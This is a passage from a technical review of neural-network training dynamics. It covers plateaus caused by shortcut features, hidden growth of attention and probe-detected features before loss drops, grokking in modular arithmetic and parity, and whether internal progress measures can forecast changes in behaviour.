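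The main network had two attention layers and nothing between them. Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions with those of each strategy throughout training. It first gave all symbols equal probability, then quickly came to match the symbol counts. It improved only slightly for a long period, then switched abruptly to pair counts. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a larger network used symbol counts and then pair counts before it learned the full solution.

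By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head and have tried to predict when it will form. One-layer transformers never did noticeably better than predicting from symbol counts, even with eight times as much training.

To test whether learning the symbol counts delays learning the pairs, Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains. In a two-symbol chain, if A and B are equally likely to repeat, both are equally common in the long run, so all the useful information is in the pairs. The researchers trained networks on chains ranging from roughly this case to ones where symbol counts are the best strategy, and tested every network on the original kind of chain. Networks learned much faster, without a long plateau,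 when symbol counts carried little information.

That is good evidence of a delay, but the change also affects how much the network gains from learning the pairs. In an illustrative calculation for long two-symbol sequences from the original chains, symbol counts lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.56, and pair counts lower it by another 0.08, to 0.48. If both symbols are equally likely to repeat, symbol counts don't help, and pair counts lower the loss by 0.19, from 0.69 to 0.50. A fitted cue slows the core feature in a similar way, by removing much of the error that would otherwise drive its growth. The experiment doesn't establish that the smaller gain causes the delay, and Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

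They also analysed a simplified two-layer model. After one gradient step from uniform weights, the second layer has begun to match identical symbols, but the first layer has mainly learned to favour the current position, which doesn't help it find the previous symbol. The gradient favours the previous position only at the second step, once the second layer has started to match symbols. Progress in one layer therefore depends on progress in the other, much as each weight in the disjoint-PolyNet depends on the rest.

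This explains the order of learning better than it explains the length of the plateau, because the simplified model spent little or no time on symbol counts. But the analysis also makes the surprising prediction that the first layer will temporarily favour looking back three or five symbols as well as one. The full transformers showed this pattern shortly before their final drop in loss.

### Is the harder solution growing or stalled?

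*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why a network might stay on symbol counts or pair counts for so long. The gradient on each weight is an average of the network's errors, each multiplied by the weight's effect on the output. Suppose this effect depends only on the last symbol, and the predictions are already correct on average for each last symbol. The errors then cancel and the gradient is zero, even though using the last two symbols would improve the predictions.

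They prove that a simplified transformer can be in almost exactly this position, with a gradient that approaches zero as the sequences get longer and the attention weights get larger. In their experiment with five symbols, where each symbol depended on the previous two, both heads in the first layer first learned to attend to the previous symbol. One switched to the symbol before that only as the network left the plateau. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar progression, in which heads first compete for one dominant pattern and then specialise one after another.

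This is a reason not to assume that the core feature keeps growing steadily during every plateau. In the Boolean task at λ = 0.9, the gradient that builds this feature is still 36% of its normal size after the network has fitted the cue. At the points that Varre and colleagues construct, there is almost no gradient towards the harder solution, so a network very close to such a point could be nearly stalled. But their theorem doesn't cover the path training takes, and they leave open how the network escapes.

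### Attention that improves while the loss is flat

The hidden growth is easier to see in Gopalani and Hu's moving-sum task. The network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and adds each later number to the one before it, keeping the remainder after division by 17. An input that starts 5, 14, 9 should produce 5, 2, 6. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and trains on 256 new sequences per step.

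The model soon copied the first number correctly but got most of the others wrong. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were identical to the one that followed. The hidden states at output positions after the first had also become nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The final layer therefore received almost the same information at these positions, which may be why the model kept giving the same answer.

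Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions in other tasks too. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the network first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a list, it produced the right numbers in the wrong order.

To measure progress on the moving sum, they calculated

attention on the relevant positions / attention on all positions

using absolute values, because attention can be negative in this network. The ratio rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and more gradually than accuracy. Part of the rise came during the flat stretch of loss described earlier.

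To test whether the rise in attention mattered or was only a side effect of some other change, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by a constant during training. With a constant of 10 from the start, the network learned the task sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6. Starting the multiplication at step 25, 50 or 75 also sped up learning. Constants of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

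In another experiment, they took the embeddings (the vectors that represent each number and its position) and attention weights from a fully trained network, kept them fixed, and trained the remaining layers from random weights. The plateau largely disappeared. When they instead fixed only the trained embeddings, or only the trained layer of neurons that follows attention, a substantial plateau remained. Attention was therefore the only trained component that made a large difference, which shows that not just any trained component would have had the same effect.

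In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results on two other tasks. In one, a transformer read 16 random bits and produced 16 new ones, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in sudden steps as the network learned which inputs mattered for each output. When they increased the attention on the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

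In the other task, each cell in a row changed according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With extra attention on the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, whatever the row's length.

These interventions show that learning where to attend limits how fast the network learns the task. They don't show that the gradual rise in attention during an ordinary plateau causes the plateau to end, because they gave the network information about the correct positions that it would otherwise have had to learn.

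### Early training in Pythia and OLMo

Gopalani and Hu also looked for repeated outputs and parallel hidden states in two families of openly released language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. They gave each model 100 multiple-choice science questions, let it generate eight tokens per question, and compared the hidden states. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs were one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and had fallen to about 0.43 by step 600.

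Language models therefore go through an early phase like the one in the small transformers. But Gopalani and Hu did not measure whether useful attention patterns were growing in these models during that phase, so the results are not evidence of hidden progress. They also did not change the models' attention to see whether the phase would end sooner.

### Quiet features in ten algorithms

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for specific intermediate results inside transformers. They did 18,544 training runs on ten tasks, including binary arithmetic, graph searches, and finding the part of a list with the largest sum. On six of them, the loss had a clear slow phase, in which it was flat or fell gradually, and then dropped rapidly.

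In binary addition, a network could form an intermediate result without reducing the loss. Each output bit is the parity of three bits: one from each number and the carry from the previous position. A network that has worked out the carry but uses only one of the two input bits will still guess correctly half the time. Naidu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their tasks in general, that the loss hardly falls until the network has all the necessary pieces.

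For each intermediate result, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and position where it was relevant, using 10,000 examples that the network had not trained on. They chose the best layer for each position and tested the probe on another 1,000 examples. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure on a network with random weights. Probes for some results, such as the carry, beat the baseline before the network's loss began to drop. They call such results quiet features.

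In the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, quiet features appeared first at early positions in the sequence. In breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of their distance from a starting point, the quiet feature was the queue, the list of points waiting for the algorithm to process them. It appeared first at later positions.

In many of this study's plots, the horizontal axis is the amount of computation available for training, and each point is a separate network trained from scratch. A plateau in these plots means that networks with larger budgets did no better, not that a single run stopped improving for a while. A network trained on a small budget also differs from a partly trained network with a large budget, because each run gradually reduces its step size on its own schedule.

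Naidu and colleagues also probed checkpoints from individual runs and again found quiet features before the loss dropped. These results are more relevant to hidden progress. But they plotted only runs that used the smallest budget that reached 100% test accuracy, so the plots don't show how often quiet features appear in a run that never succeeds.

To test whether the networks used these features, the researchers removed each one along its probe's direction, much as in amnesic probing, and compared the effect with that of removing a random direction. The table shows the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, for the two arithmetic tasks. The "first operand" is the next input bit from the first number.

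| Arithmetic task | Without the carry | Without the first operand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding 16-bit numbers | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| Adding 32-bit numbers | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| Adding 64-bit numbers | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| Multiplying 16-bit numbers | −20.3 | −0.05 |

Removing the carry seriously hurt performance in every case. The results for the first operand varied much more, perhaps because some networks kept another copy of the bit or could still read it from the input. In breadth-first search, removing the queue lowered performance by 43.6 points. In the largest-sum task, the quiet feature was whether the previous number is negative, and removing it lowered performance by only 4.1 points.

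A bigger problem is that the addition networks had already mastered the task before the researchers removed anything. Naidu and colleagues report a test loss of less than one billionth at that point. The test therefore shows that a finished network uses the carry, but not that an early form of the carry, present during the plateau, helped bring about the later drop in loss.

The early and late forms might differ. Across computing budgets, the probes for many quiet features got worse again after the drop, though they stayed better than the random baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that networks with the largest budgets may represent these features differently, but they did not investigate this.

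### Curves, ablations and interventions

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest, for the specific claim that hidden growth leads to a later change in behaviour.

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An internal curve that rises during the plateau | Probes for the carry | Something changes before the loss drops | The change may be a side effect |
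| An ablation that damages performance | Removing the carry from a finished network | The network uses the feature | The feature's early growth may not have mattered |
| An intervention that moves the transition | Scaling attention during training | The component affects when the network learns the task | Its natural growth may not set the timing |

Ablation and intervention test different things, so this ranking wouldn't hold for every purpose. For example, removing the carry is a better test of how a trained network adds numbers. For hidden progress, timing matters, and only an intervention during training can change it. Gopalani and Hu have the strongest case of the three main studies because they measured attention during the plateau and then changed the plateau's length by altering attention. Edelman and colleagues also changed the length of a plateau, but by changing the data, which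 makes it harder to tell which part of the network was responsible.

A more direct test would be to undo the hidden growth by resetting the attention weights to their starting values halfway through the plateau, leaving everything else unchanged, and continuing training. If that growth mattered, the loss should drop later than in a run without the reset. Resetting an equally large set of other weights would provide a control.

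Baherwani and colleagues ran a related test on Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, using simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The models gained these abilities abruptly, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer rather than accuracy. For each ability, the researchers copied attention patterns from up to 16 heads of the first checkpoint that had it into the previous checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps earlier. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance.

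The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the right attention patterns. This hidden progress took place outside the component that was limiting the model's performance. The researchers selected the heads that most increased the probability of the correct answer on the same example, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

In language models, attention patterns do not always grow visibly before performance improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces an attention head in a 160-million-parameter model whose performance on one task falls below chance and then recovers. The share of the head's attention on its eventual target fell from 4.7% at step 512 to 2.1% at step 1,000 and 0.9% at step 2,000, when performance was at its lowest. By step 3,000, during the recovery, it had risen to 84.9%. The rise may have been gradual between those last two checkpoints.

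## Grokking and whether it shares a mechanism with shortcut plateaus

In grokking, a network fits every training example long before it does well on new ones. The best-understood case is modular addition, where the general solution grows for thousands of steps before test accuracy improves. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. It is less clear that this growth has the same cause as growth on a shortcut plateau, because a network that has memorised its training set makes almost no errors on it.

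### How a transformer adds on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch was a single step.

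The network learned to treat each number as a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, and the network's embedding holds the sine and cosine of that angle. Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles, which the middle of the network does with two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The last layer gives each possible answer c a score that contains the term

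cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This term reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the correct answer.

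Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The network's outputs for all pairs (a, b) can be written as a sum of waves in a and b. Nanda and colleagues used this to separate the circular solution from the memorised one at each point in training.

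- For restricted loss, they keep only the constant term and the 20 wave terms that belong to the five key frequencies, and then compute the loss. This shows how well the circular solution would do without the memorised one.
- For excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies, keep everything else, and compute the loss on the training examples. This shows how well the network would fit its training set without the circular solution.

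Excluded loss relies on the idea that memorisation is spread over many frequencies, so that removing five of them does little damage to it.

The two measures divide training into three phases. A circuit here is the set of weights that carries out the circular calculation.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
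| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training loss is also flat during circuit formation, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network is shifting from fitting the training examples with memorised details to fitting them with the circular solution.

Test loss stays high in this phase because the memorised part of the network still distorts its answers to new pairs. The loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes that part, so the sudden improvement comes after the network has built the circuit. In the Boolean task at high λ, by contrast, the cue neurons remain after the network has learned the core parity.

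In these experiments, grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it never happened without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler weights). It also depended on the amount of data. With enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together.

Changing the weight decay moves the transition, but it affects every weight in the network, so it doesn't isolate the circuit's early growth the way Gopalani and Hu's changes to attention did.

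### The same parity with a fixed training set

Barak and colleagues connect grokking with hidden progress more directly, because they saw both in networks trained on parity. In the runs with fixed training sets, they trained networks of 100 ReLU neurons in batches of 32 and varied the number of examples and the weight decay.

The networks grokked when the number of training examples was intermediate. Training and test error were almost equal when there were many examples, and the networks did not find the parity when there were too few. More weight decay let them generalise from fewer examples, but too much stopped them from learning anything.

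A fixed training set can contain enough information to identify the parity long before the network finds it. For a parity of three bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible choices of bits, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong choices that still fit is about 0.02. A network that groks on a few hundred examples therefore had enough data from the start and needed more training time.

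For the fixed sets, Barak and colleagues show only training curves, not the weights, so their results don't show whether the relevant weights grow in the same way in both settings. Gning and Dohmatob cite Merrill and colleagues, who did look inside such networks and attribute grokking on parity to competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises.

### How much error is left to learn from

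On a shortcut plateau with fresh data, the network can remove its remaining error only by learning the core feature. If it becomes more confident in the cue, its errors on majority examples shrink, but its errors on minority examples grow. At λ = 0.9, the best compromise leaves an average error of 0.18, as calculated earlier. Each batch of 64 contains about six minority examples, which are always new, so memorising earlier ones doesn't help.

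A network that has memorised its training set avoids this compromise, because it can become more confident on every example at once by making its outputs larger. If the output favours the correct label by 10 in log-odds on every example, the error is about 0.000045, roughly 4,000 times smaller than on the shortcut plateau. If the hidden weights are the same, the gradient that could build the core feature is smaller by the same factor.

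Weight decay keeps the error from vanishing completely because it shrinks the weights, which makes the network less confident. The gradient then restores the lost confidence, which favours solutions that get more confidence from the same amount of weight. This fits Nanda and colleagues' explanation of cleanup, in which the circular solution replaces the memorised one because it needs less weight.

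| | Shortcut plateau with fresh data | Grokking plateau with a fixed set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What fits the training data | The cue, on a share λ of examples | Memorised details, on all examples |
| Average training error | 0.18 at λ = 0.9 | Usually close to zero |
| Role of weight decay | Not needed for the core gradient | Needed in Nanda and colleagues' runs, but not in every model |
| Flat accuracy curves | Training at 90%, balanced at 50% | Training at 100%, test at a low level |
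| What happens to the early solution | Cue neurons remain at high λ | Weight decay removes the memorised part |

A network with a fixed training set can combine the two columns by using the cue for the majority examples and memorising the minority, as described earlier for Waterbirds. This may be why many of Qiu and colleagues' runs on 20,000 fixed examples never learned the core parity.

The early solutions may also develop differently. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a common account of grokking as a move from "lazy" to "rich" learning. In this account, the network first fits the training data while its internal features barely change, and reorganises them later. In the Boolean task, by contrast, the weights on the cue bits grow sharply at the start, so the network has already learned a new feature, though the wrong one, by the time it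 reaches the shortcut plateau.

### The case for a single mechanism

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Khanh and Hoa (2026) argue that grokking and the late move from a shortcut to a core feature are the same phenomenon. They suggest that sudden new abilities in large language models may be another example.

The argument starts from a training set that a network can fit in more than one way. The structured solution needs smaller weights than the shortcut or memorised solution, but the network finds the shortcut first. Once the network fits the data, the training loss provides almost no gradient, so weight decay slowly moves the network towards the solution with smaller weights.

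Let V be the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared weights, and let ω be the weight decay, as before. Their delay law is

delay ∝ (1/ω) × log(V of the shortcut / V of the structured solution)

The logarithm appears because weight decay multiplies V by the same factor at every step. Halving the weight decay should double the delay, and squaring the ratio of the norms should also only double it. Khanh and Hoa predict three regimes: with weak weight decay the network keeps using the shortcut, with moderate decay it stops using it late, and with too much it fails to learn.

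The law fits results on modular arithmetic well. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a companion paper, the delay in modular addition was inversely proportional to the weight decay over a middle range of values. All 20 runs on modular multiplication also grokked. Their memorised solutions had a squared norm of about 9,600, compared with 3,900 for addition, and their delays were longer, as the law implies.

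The derivation has a gap, however. The proof sets the training gradient to zero, which leaves only weight decay, and weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion. In a ReLU network without bias terms, this makes the output smaller but doesn't change any predictions, so something other than weight decay must replace one solution with the other.

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step. Over the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, that decay alone would have made every weight about 3,000 times smaller. The network kept fitting its training set throughout, so the gradient must have been continually rebuilding weights.

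### Coloured borders on photographs

To test the idea on a shortcut, Khanh and Hoa added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own colour, which they put on a share λ of its training images, and they gave the rest of its images a random wrong colour. They trained a six-layer network for 200 epochs and tested it on images without borders, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

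| Correlation strength λ | Accuracy without borders |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1 | 10.2% |

(Khanh and Hoa write ρ for the correlation strength and use λ for weight decay.)

A stronger shortcut clearly made the network worse at recognising the objects. Norms aren't needed to explain this, because a stronger shortcut also leaves less error to drive learning of the core feature, as the factor 4λ(1 − λ) shows for two classes.

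The result at λ = 1 does not fit the delay law well. At this setting, the border alone can fit every training image, as the theory assumes, so weight decay should eventually move the network to the structured solution. Khanh and Hoa say that a stronger shortcut widens the gap between the norms until the switch no longer happens, but by their formula a wider gap increases the delay only logarithmically. A longer run at λ = 1 could help show whether the switch is delayed or never happens.

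The delay was not proportional to 1/ω in these experiments. The predicted regimes also fit the six-layer network poorly. At λ = 0.95, accuracy without borders was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate weight decay and 26–44% with strong weight decay. By these numbers, accuracy was highest with weak weight decay, where the shortcut was predicted to persist, although Khanh and Hoa describe it as peaking in the middle range. ResNet-18, a larger network, did best at the middle of three weight-decay values, with 69.8% accuracy compared with 60.0% and 49.5% at the other two.

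Their comparison of different versions of ResNet-18 is more informative about the norm itself. One version rescaled the network's internal values with batch normalisation and another with group normalisation. Their squared norms fell 66% and 67% from their peaks, but they scored 78.1% and 50.5% on images without borders. Khanh and Hoa conclude that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is doubtful, because their six-layer network scored up to 69% with weak weight decay, while its norm fell by less than 1%.

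Image networks sometimes switch from a shortcut to a core feature late in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network trained on a two-class version of coloured MNIST that learned the colour quickly and later came to rely mainly on the digit. However, randomness in the data could keep the colour dominant, so weight decay is not the only influence on the outcome.

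### No transition on Waterbirds

Khanh and Hoa also trained the six-layer network on Waterbirds, with six levels of weight decay between 0.0001 and 1. More weight decay gave a smaller final norm, as expected, but the network never switched from using the background to using the bird, and worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every level.

This is a weak test of the theory, because networks that start from random weights generally fail to learn the birds from so few photographs. But Khanh and Hoa count the failure as something their theory predicts. They introduce a condition called clean norm separation, which modular arithmetic meets and Waterbirds does not. The condition requires, among other things, a sharp transition from the shortcut to the structured solution. If we can only check the condition by watching for the transition, we can't use it to predict whether the transition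 will happen.

More fundamentally, the paper is inconsistent about which norm is larger. The shortcut has the larger norm in the formal definition, but the smaller norm in a later remark explaining why the network finds the shortcut first, and in the discussion of language models.

The argument requires the network to learn the shortcut first and weight decay to then drive it away from the shortcut. A network that starts from small weights should reach a small-norm solution first, but weight decay will only drive it away from a large-norm solution. If the shortcut has the smaller norm, the logarithm in the delay law is negative and weight decay favours the shortcut.

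For memorisation, the formal definition is plausible. Memorising more examples takes more weight, while the circular solution handles all pairs with a fixed amount. An easy cue is different because it often takes little computation. Barak and colleagues note that a two-layer ReLU network needs at least k hidden neurons to represent a parity of k bits. By that count, the degree-4 cue in the Boolean task needs at least four neurons and the degree-10 core parity needs at least ten. Neuron count is not the same as norm, but the difference suggests that weight decay may well favour the cue.

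### Weight decay and the layout of the training set

Even in modular arithmetic, weight decay does not fully explain grokking. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that minimising the weights only makes the network's embeddings more uniform, meaning that the vectors for different numbers are more evenly arranged. Whether this helps on new pairs of numbers depends on which pairs the training set contains.

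They tested this on addition modulo 97. When they trained on a random 30% of the pairs, test accuracy began to rise around epoch 5,000 and reached 100%. They then moved a block of pairs from the full grid into the test set and trained on 30% of the remaining pairs. The table shows the best test accuracy for four of these layouts.

| Pairs removed from the training data | Best test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
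| Both numbers from 0 to 30 | 99.0% |
| Both numbers from 0 to 60 | 57.3% |
| First number from 0 to 40 | 89.9% |
| First number from 0 to 67 | 7.6% |

The weight decay was the same, so weight decay alone doesn't guarantee that the network will generalise. But the training sets also got smaller. Taking 30% of the available pairs gives about 2,800 examples for the full grid, about 1,700 with the largest square removed, and about 840 with the widest strip removed. Since the amount of data also affects grokking, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

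Another of their results avoids this problem. When they replaced a + b with a² + ab + b², the network's test accuracy levelled off below 100% even with randomly chosen training pairs. Increasing the share of pairs used for training from 50% to 70% raised the percentage of test pairs it got right, but not the number.

Gu and colleagues also object that earlier progress measures, including those based on waves, describe what a network with small weights looks like but don't explain why it has to look that way. They propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers. In their one-layer network, this distance fell together with test loss.

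This measure also has weaknesses. Weight decay could lower it just by making all the embeddings smaller, since the distance isn't divided by their size. When Gu and colleagues added more layers, the measure kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down.

Three other papers also separate grokking from a simple fall in the weight norm:

- *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights. The network still learned modular addition late, although the ordinary norm, the one in Khanh and Hoa's law, went up.
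- *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm fixed during training. Networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but the time they took depended exponentially on it.
- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a control with matched norms, and found that a change in the network's representation was the signal that came just before generalisation.

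The experiment with a fixed norm is the most direct of these. It supports the idea that the norm affects how quickly a network groks, but the delay law describes a norm that decreases from large to small, which doesn't happen in a network that groks at a constant norm.

Parity is another difficult case because results conflict. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports that none of 15 runs on parity grokked. The networks memorised and generalised at the same time, and their final norm was larger than the norm at which they had fitted the training set. The theory predicts no delay when the final norm is the larger of the two, so the paper counts this as a success. Yet Barak and colleagues reliably saw grokking on parity, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports the same. Whether parity produces grokking seems to depend on the set-up, so these 15 runs are weak evidence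 about the task in general.

### Grokking as a mismatch between training and test data

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, propose that grokking comes from a distribution shift, meaning that the mix of examples differs between the training and test data. In their first experiment, each of four classes had two subclasses, and the centres of all eight were equally far apart. They made some subclasses rare in the training set but not in the test set. For example, with 2,000 training examples, each rare subclass might have 84 and each common one 416.

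When the training set contained no examples of the rare subclasses, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. When it contained a few, the network fitted the training set first and generalised late. This delay also occurred with 4,000 or 5,000 training examples, as long as the imbalance was extreme. By contrast, enlarging a balanced training set weakened grokking.

In a second experiment, the subclasses of each class were close together. Networks could generalise late even to subclasses missing from the training set, presumably because neighbouring subclasses contained enough information about them.

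The rare subclasses resemble the minority examples in a shortcut task, since both are a small part of the training data and a larger part of the test data. Removing either from the training data can stop the network from ever doing well on the test. Distribution shift fits shortcut plateaus better than it fits standard grokking, because with fresh data a shortcut lowers test accuracy only when the test set has a different mix of examples from the training set.

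Experiments on modular addition usually draw training and test pairs at random from the same grid. Carvalho and colleagues would say that a small random sample still differs from the whole grid, but so does any finite sample. If every such difference counts as a shift, their account does little to explain why some networks generalise late and others at once.

Their experiments had another source of delay. They multiplied the networks' starting weights by eight, and *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* cites a proof that larger starting weights can delay generalisation. Everything else was the same when they changed the imbalance, so the imbalance did make a difference. But the experiments don't show that it would cause grokking in a network with ordinary starting weights.

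### Leftover error in a model with a planted core feature

Gning and Dohmatob's model with one weak core feature and many noise features, published in October 2026, is simple enough to show what drives the late improvement. The core feature equals the label times a small number ε, and there are d noise features. The model's output is

output = θ × label + (noise weights · noise features)

where θ is ε times the product of two weights. The model learns from n fixed examples by reducing the squared error. Its accuracy on new data is

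test accuracy = Φ(θ / size of the noise weights)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a ratio of 0 gives 50% and a ratio of 1.645 gives 95%. The model therefore generalises better if θ grows or if the noise weights shrink. This is a small-scale version of circuit formation and cleanup.

The noise weights quickly remove about a share d/n of the squared error. After that, without weight decay, θ grows at a rate of approximately

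2ε × (1 − d/n) × θ(1 − θ)

In one of their settings, n = 400 and d = 360, so fitting the noise removes about 90% of the squared error. By then, training accuracy is about 99.9% in an illustrative calculation, even though θ is still close to zero. The model slowly learns the core feature from the remaining tenth of the squared error, but someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that it had already memorised everything.

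θ has to grow to about 0.83 for the model to reach 95% test accuracy in this setting. If θ starts at 0.01, this takes about 3,100 units of training time for ε = 0.01 and about 310 for ε = 0.1. The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the strength of the core feature.

None of this requires weight decay, and too much weight decay stops the model from ever reaching the target. For ε = 0.01, a setting of 0.001 pushes θ back to zero. Nanda and colleagues' networks did need weight decay or some other regularisation. This difference could arise because Nanda's networks fitted their training examples almost perfectly, while Gning and Dohmatob's noise features could not.

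The two kinds of plateau can therefore have the same cause when the early solution leaves some training error. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the factor 1 − d/n slows the core feature's growth, much as 4λ(1 − λ) does in the Boolean task. The comparison applies only to how fast a known feature grows, because the core feature in their model is a single input. A network learning a parity must also find the right bits.

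When there are more noise features than examples, the noise can fit every label exactly. Then no error is left from which to learn the core feature, weight decay only shrinks that feature's weight, and test accuracy ends at chance. A shortcut has the same effect at λ = 1.

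## Whether progress measures can forecast a change in behaviour

Researchers have found many internal measures that rise before a network's behaviour changes, usually by going back through saved checkpoints of runs that had already succeeded. Forecasting is harder because a researcher has to predict the change before the behaviour shows any sign of it, when the run could still fail.

### What a forecast needs

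Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that earlier work on warning signals never scored them as forecasts, and sets out rules for doing so. The researcher first defines the change as a fixed level of performance, such as 95% test accuracy. A fraction of the run's own maximum won't do, because a late outlier can then move the date. The forecast itself needs five things:

- **An alarm** that uses only the checkpoints saved so far. Each run gets at most one.
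- **A lead time**, which is the number of steps from the alarm to the change. An alarm after the change earns no lead.
- **A false-alarm rate**, which is the share of runs without the change that still raise an alarm.
- **An interval** of steps in which the change should fall, with a record of how often it does.
- **A test on fresh runs**, after the researcher has frozen every threshold.

Without these requirements, a useless rule can look good. A rule that raises an alarm at step 1 of every run never misses a change and has the longest possible lead, so only its false-alarm rate shows that it is useless. A rule that detects the change as it happens can rank the runs perfectly by when they change but give no advance warning. If all runs with the same settings change at about the same step, elapsed time may predict the change as well as any internal measure.

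The false-alarm rate matters most when the change is rare. Suppose behaviour will change in 20 of 100 runs and the rule flags 18 of them. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the rule also flags four of the other 80 runs, so 18 of its 22 alarms are correct. If the rate is 25%, it flags 20 of those 80 runs, and fewer than half of its 38 alarms are correct.

Measuring this rate requires runs in which the change never happens. Some runs that show no change would have changed with more training, so an alarm in those runs may be correct. Howe therefore also builds runs in which the change is impossible, for example by removing the training data that the change depends on.

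### The hindsight objection

There is a general argument that progress measures cannot give warnings at all:

1. Researchers derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could compute restricted loss only after finding the five key frequencies in the trained network.
2. Before the change, nobody knows what the finished mechanism will be.
3. So nobody can compute the measure in time to give a warning.

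Researchers who already know when behaviour changed can also try many measures and keep one that happened to rise early. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour is retrospective. They make the same point about the local learning coefficient, which describes how flat the loss is around the current weights. The coefficient changes at recognisable stages of training, but researchers have matched it to those stages only after training ended.

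The reply is that the second premise holds only for the first network of its kind. Once researchers have analysed some finished networks, they can write down a rule and apply it unchanged to new ones. If the rule works there, it is a real forecast, wherever the idea came from. But this reply covers only changes someone has already seen in a similar network, so it doesn't help with an ability that no model has had.

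Not every progress measure requires knowing in advance how the network will compute a feature. Decoded core correlation, for example, requires examples labelled with the core feature instead. Researchers studying shortcuts often know the core feature before training starts, so the need for advance knowledge is a weaker objection there than it is for an unforeseen ability.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

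Howe tested the reply on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. An induction head needs a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of this first-layer head as the alarm, raised when its score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the networks acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means an identical order. The alarms came a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before the networks acquired induction.

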